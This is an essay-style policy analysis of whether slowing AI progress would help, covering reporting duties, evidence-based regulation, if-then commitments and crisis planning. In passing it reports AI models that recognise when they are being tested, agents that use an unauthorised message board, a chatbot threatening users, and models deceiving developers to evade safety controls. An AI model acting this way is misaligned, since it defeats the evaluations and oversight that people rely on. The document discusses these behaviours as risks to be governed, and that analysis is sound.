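Some opponents think a slowdown could stop AI from ever reaching its potential. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), written under a pseudonym, argues that recent progress has depended on enormous growth in investment, and that investors would not easily return after a pause, leaving only the slower improvement of computer chips to drive progress. On this view, never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, since everyone alive would eventually die without it. The objection is stronger against a long pause than against a 60-day wait. Investors also seemed unworried by the pretraining delay, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it. However, Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day.

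Pacing has downsides even if it works. New medicines arrive later, and some people die waiting for them. If advanced AI would eventually prevent one in ten of the roughly 60 million deaths a year worldwide, a four-month delay would lead to about two million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.025 percentage points, so the answer depends heavily on whether four months would reduce the risk at all. Rivals may also catch up. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the United States is far enough ahead to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, but he considers the possibility that China might pool its computers or that export controls might fail. More groups could also become able to build dangerous systems. If the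 cost of a given level of performance keeps falling tenfold every two years, as it did after GPT-3, a one-year delay would cut the cost of building a model at that level to about a third by the time the leaders reached it.

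## Would the extra time be used, and could institutions move faster?

A year's delay in AI progress would help only if people used the year to prepare, and governments have already left a good deal of time unused. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) lists 15 measures that would help a government learn about AI risks, such as registering powerful models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By February 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release, the United States and Britain had each fully adopted one of the 15, a government institute that studies advanced AI. The European Union had adopted nine. Most of the measures only require companies to keep records and share them, so expense probably doesn't explain why governments haven't adopted more of them.

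### Why the time might go to waste

Officials tend to work on dangers they can see. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, a Texas team co-led by Peter Hotez developed a vaccine against the virus, and by 2016 it was ready to test in people. Hotez later told Congress that he could not find anyone to pay for the trials because SARS had disappeared. The years between SARS and COVID-19 were the kind of extra time that a slowdown in AI progress would provide.

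A slowdown might even reduce the attention AI gets. In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that policymakers had become unusually willing to act, partly because Claude Mythos Preview had shown that AI threatened cybersecurity. If such systems appeared half as often, Kingdon's policy windows might open half as often too.

Industries also use extra time to organise against rules. Casper and colleagues describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that companies used on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. The companies promoted research that cast doubt on the danger, then argued that it was too early to act. S. J. Green, who led research at British American Tobacco and helped to run its campaign, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues worry about something similar in AI. A 2024 article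 calling for "evidence-based" AI policy had 17 authors, and they found that five had company ties that the article did not list. Those ties don't make the article wrong, and people outside the industry have made the same argument.

Entrenchment would also continue during a slowdown, as people came to depend on the AI they already had. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, add that some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will gain most. The United States and China might promise now to share the benefits of superintelligence, because most people would prefer a guaranteed fifth of the benefits to a one-in-five chance of all of them. A country that had clearly won would have little reason to make that promise. A slowdown would therefore help most if it came while the outcome was still uncertain.

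MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest speeding up AI progress now as one way to slow the "intelligence explosion" later. If researchers found more of the possible improvements in algorithms now, fewer would remain for AI to find in a rush later, and the fastest period would be less extreme. A slowdown today could leave more improvements for that period, when people would have the least time to respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't estimate how large this effect would be, and speeding up now would also bring the dangerous period closer.

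### Do societies act only under pressure?

The COVID-19 vaccines are probably the best evidence that pressure makes institutions faster. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Moderna settled on a vaccine design within days. Britain and the United States authorised the first vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, in December. The fastest vaccine before that, for mumps, took about four years. Governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so factories could start production early.

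The pandemic itself also sped up the trials. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 43,000 people and based their main result on 170 COVID-19 cases. If the virus had been spreading at a tenth of the rate, the trial would have needed roughly ten times as long to collect as many cases. This was a grim form of learning by use, since the evidence came quickly only because so many people were getting ill.

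But the vaccines also depended on earlier research. Researchers had studied messenger RNA, the molecule the vaccines rely on, for decades. They had also learned from work on MERS, a related disease, how to hold the virus's spike protein in the right shape. Without such a foundation, a vaccine can take far longer. In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years. More than 40 years later none has been licensed, despite enormous need and heavy spending.

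Urgency did not remove every procedural delay either. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that an important FDA meeting on the Pfizer vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the agency had to give 15 days' public notice. The notice rule can explain only part of the wait, because Pfizer applied for authorisation 20 days before the meeting and FDA staff used that time to check the data.

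Pressure can also produce bad rules. In May 1991 a pit bull terrier badly injured a six-year-old girl in Bradford, England, after other widely reported attacks. The House of Commons passed the Dangerous Dogs Act in one day, and it became law in July. It banned four types of dog, identified mainly by their appearance, and required courts to have illegal dogs destroyed, until Parliament gave judges more discretion in 1997. Doctors who counted bites at one emergency department before the Act and two years afterwards found little change, and the rate of hospital admissions for dog bites in England more than doubled between 1998 and 2018. The banned types had never caused most bites, but they were the ones in the news. Legislators could make the same mistake with AI if they responded to the Hugging Face attack by requiring companies to isolate tests from the internet, but ignored the agents that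 companies use for ordinary work.

Societies sometimes act on a forecast. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, predicted that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. The United States banned the gases from most spray cans in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. But spray cans were the easy part, because substitutes existed. Governments agreed to cut worldwide production of the gases only in 1987, after the hole had been reported. Pressure from visible harm may therefore matter less for whether a society acts than for how much cost it will accept.

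### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers face what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts guided the report, which sets out what researchers know to help ease the dilemma but makes no policy recommendations.

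Waiting may not bring clear evidence, either. Bengio and colleagues find that models now more often recognise when someone is testing them, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. Test results could therefore become less reliable as models become more dangerous. Criminals already use AI for fraud and blackmail, but there is little systematic data on how often they do so.

Amodei defends Anthropic's decision to seek transparency rules first. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, it was clear that AI might one day help people build biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but not what form the danger would take or how to test for it. Anthropic had seen the problem in its own safety policy. When it wrote a fixed list of requirements for future models, it risked devoting 95% of its compliance effort to requirements that mattered little, while missing some of the largest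 risks. Laws are harder to rewrite than company policies, so Anthropic supported the state laws that require developers to disclose safety procedures and report serious incidents.

By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules like those for aircraft. Independent testers would check the most powerful models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. He admitted that policymakers' early steps were "at least a year out of step" with AI. At the four-month doubling time used earlier, the length of tasks AI can complete grows eightfold in a year.

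His proposal also went beyond his own principle. By his account, only the cyber risk had become plain. He wrote that biological risks "may soon follow", so a law covering them would rest partly on a forecast. He was more patient about stronger measures, such as treating the most powerful systems like nuclear materials, and said people should not get ahead of themselves. Three months later he was calling for limits on the pace of AI progress. Anyone who waits for each danger to become clear before choosing the next rule may have very little time between rules.

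Casper and colleagues wrote 16 months before Amodei's essay. They were answering people who wanted more evidence before regulating, including California's governor, who had vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024. They distinguish rules about what developers may do with AI ("substantive" rules) from rules about how they do it ("process" rules). In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to pass process rules sooner, because those rules produce the evidence.

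Casper and colleagues therefore agree with Amodei about transparency, but they trust companies less to provide it voluntarily. They point out that Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers they find, because the documents could be used against them in court. A legal duty to keep records removes the advantage of not looking for dangers. Casper and colleagues consider the burden of such duties small compared with the risks. That is plausible for a few very large companies, though Anthropic's experience suggests that paperwork can take staff away from more important safety work.

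A hypothetical example shows when it is better to learn before regulating. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, that it would do damage worth 100, and that a well-aimed rule would halve the damage. Legislators who know little might have only a one-in-four chance of aiming the rule well. The rule would then prevent damage worth 1.25 on average (0.1 × 0.25 × 50), so it would not be worthwhile if it cost 3. Now suppose that a reporting duty costing 0.3 would, within a year, raise the chance of a well-aimed rule to three in four. The rule would then prevent damage worth 3.75 on average, leaving a net benefit of 0.45 after subtracting the cost of both measures.

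If there is a 20% chance that the damage arrives before the rule, the rule prevents only 3 on average, and the plan has a net loss of 0.3. If slower progress cut that chance to 10%, the plan would be just worthwhile again, with a net gain of about 0.08. But without the reporting duty, legislators would know no more at the end of the year, so the extra time would be worth nothing.

### What reporting duties speed up

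Aviation has one of the best-known systems for learning from near misses, and a failure to share a warning led to it. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1976 the FAA and NASA set up a confidential system that lets pilots and controllers report such events to NASA instead of to the FAA, which could punish them.

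AI reporting duties work differently, because they apply to companies and set deadlines.

| Law | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |

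The EU also has a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, whose main rules it has postponed.

These deadlines would have made little difference to the Hugging Face attack, because most of the delay came before OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in. A duty to report would have helped only if it covered the first sightings in May. California's definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round safety controls, but only if the incident shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Agents that quietly use an unauthorised message board might not qualify.

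Existing reporting requirements also miss much of what happens inside companies. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, find that these requirements either cover the internal use of AI for research inadequately or don't specify which measurements companies must report. They suggest standard reports on how much research AI does, how quickly algorithms improve, and what goes wrong with internal systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) records wide agreement among researchers that governments could help by setting up such reporting.

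An incident report is useful only if someone can act on it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that reporting laws assume whoever receives a report can work out the cause, contain the damage and repair it. Public incident databases don't give recipients that ability, because they sort failures by cause and harm instead of by remedy. An official might learn from the AI Incident Database that similar attacks have happened before, but not which agency has the power to disconnect a rogue agent's computers. Faster reporting shortens the first steps of the response lag, but most of the delay in responding to social media came later.

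### Rules and plans agreed in advance

Legislators could shorten the later steps by agreeing on a response before they need it. Under an "if-then commitment", a company or government decides in advance that a specified safeguard must follow if tests show a certain dangerous ability. Nobody has to predict when the ability will appear, and the rule imposes little burden until it does. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a similar signal for the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Without an agreed signal, each advance might seem too small to justify alarm.

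Measuring the signal is harder than choosing it. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that AI completed 26% of the company's AI research with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. That is not quite the same as half the work of its researchers, but at that pace a signal could go from far off to already passed within a year. Mengesha and colleagues point out that AI companies publish different thresholds, and that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm when a model has crossed one. Companies also have reason to soften their commitments. Anthropic's current safety policy makes any slowdown depend on whether rivals take verifiable measures. Governments could set and enforce common thresholds, but disagreement over where to put them can delay action, as it has in climate negotiations.

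Mengesha and colleagues prefer planning that doesn't depend on predicting one danger correctly. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's list of national risks from 2008 to 2020, but its plans did not account for a virus that people spread before they have symptoms. The United States once based its list of emergency capabilities on 15 scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism, and kept using the list long after the threats had changed. Dutch flood planners instead choose measures that would help in many possible futures, watch for agreed signs and adjust the plan when they appear.

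To apply this to AI, Mengesha and colleagues collected 28 imagined crises involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and seizures of power. For each one, they asked whether a given government ability would help, whether officials could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They rated 13 of the 65 abilities on their list, and all but one generally needed advance preparation. In some loss-of-control scenarios, up to 12 of the 13 were indispensable, so one missing ability could make the whole response fail.

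In the researchers' ratings, the most useful abilities were getting institutions to act and working with other countries, under most of the priorities a government might choose. The researchers recommend naming a lead agency for each kind of crisis and checking that it already has contacts at AI companies and in allied governments. During the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19, officials built such networks only after the crisis had begun. The ratings are a trial run, since the researchers made them themselves and rated each ability at most twice. But naming a lead agency is cheap and would be useful even if the ratings are wrong.

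### Could AI speed up the institutions?

If AI speeds up the problem, it might also speed up the response. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up work that people can do by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science. AI advisers might also forecast a policy's effects, check lobbyists' claims, and help rival governments find a deal both would accept. A negotiating system could read both sides' secrets, propose terms, and then delete what it had read.

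Other tasks can't go faster than the people doing them. Politicians need time to understand advice before they can take responsibility for acting on it. Terms of office last years, treaties take years to negotiate, and an official who knows nothing about AI can't learn enough in an afternoon. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration in technology to technology advancing at its usual speed while everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. The COVID-19 vaccines show the same limit on a smaller scale. Design took days, while trials, manufacture and approval took most of a year, so a perfect AI designer would have saved less than a week.

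Chan and colleagues make a similar distinction between cyber and biological risks. In cybersecurity, AI could help defenders about as much as attackers, because both work mostly on computers. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make vaccines, distribute them and give them to one person at a time.

AI could also slow down agreement, so drafting laws faster doesn't guarantee that they pass sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that once people know that AI can argue persuasively for anything, they may become more suspicious of every argument, including good ones. A company that opposes a rule could use AI to draft thousands of objections, and officials might have to answer them.

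Chan and colleagues, who include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic as well as academic critics of the industry, explain how the difference in speed could become extreme. Their main measure, *r*, compares how quickly AI adds research labour with how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If *r* is above 1 once AI does all the research, progress keeps accelerating. Estimates from three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. At those values, and with no other bottleneck, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks. The estimates are based on limited data, and shortages of computing power or slow experiments could prevent the acceleration.

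At that speed, a company that took 15 days to report an incident would report it after as much progress as now happens in five months. A 72-hour deadline would allow about a month's worth. For this reason, Chan and colleagues want governments to make plans in advance and carry them out as evidence emerges. They recommend preparing emergency plans for extreme AI progress and developing ways to use AI safely in government before officials depend on it.

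Much of that preparation is ordinary administration. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025, American and British civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the most powerful publicly available AI models. Governments can change their purchasing rules, sign confidentiality agreements with developers and train staff now, even if AI progress does not slow down. Officials who first try an AI adviser during an emergency will have to decide whether to trust it while also deciding what to do.
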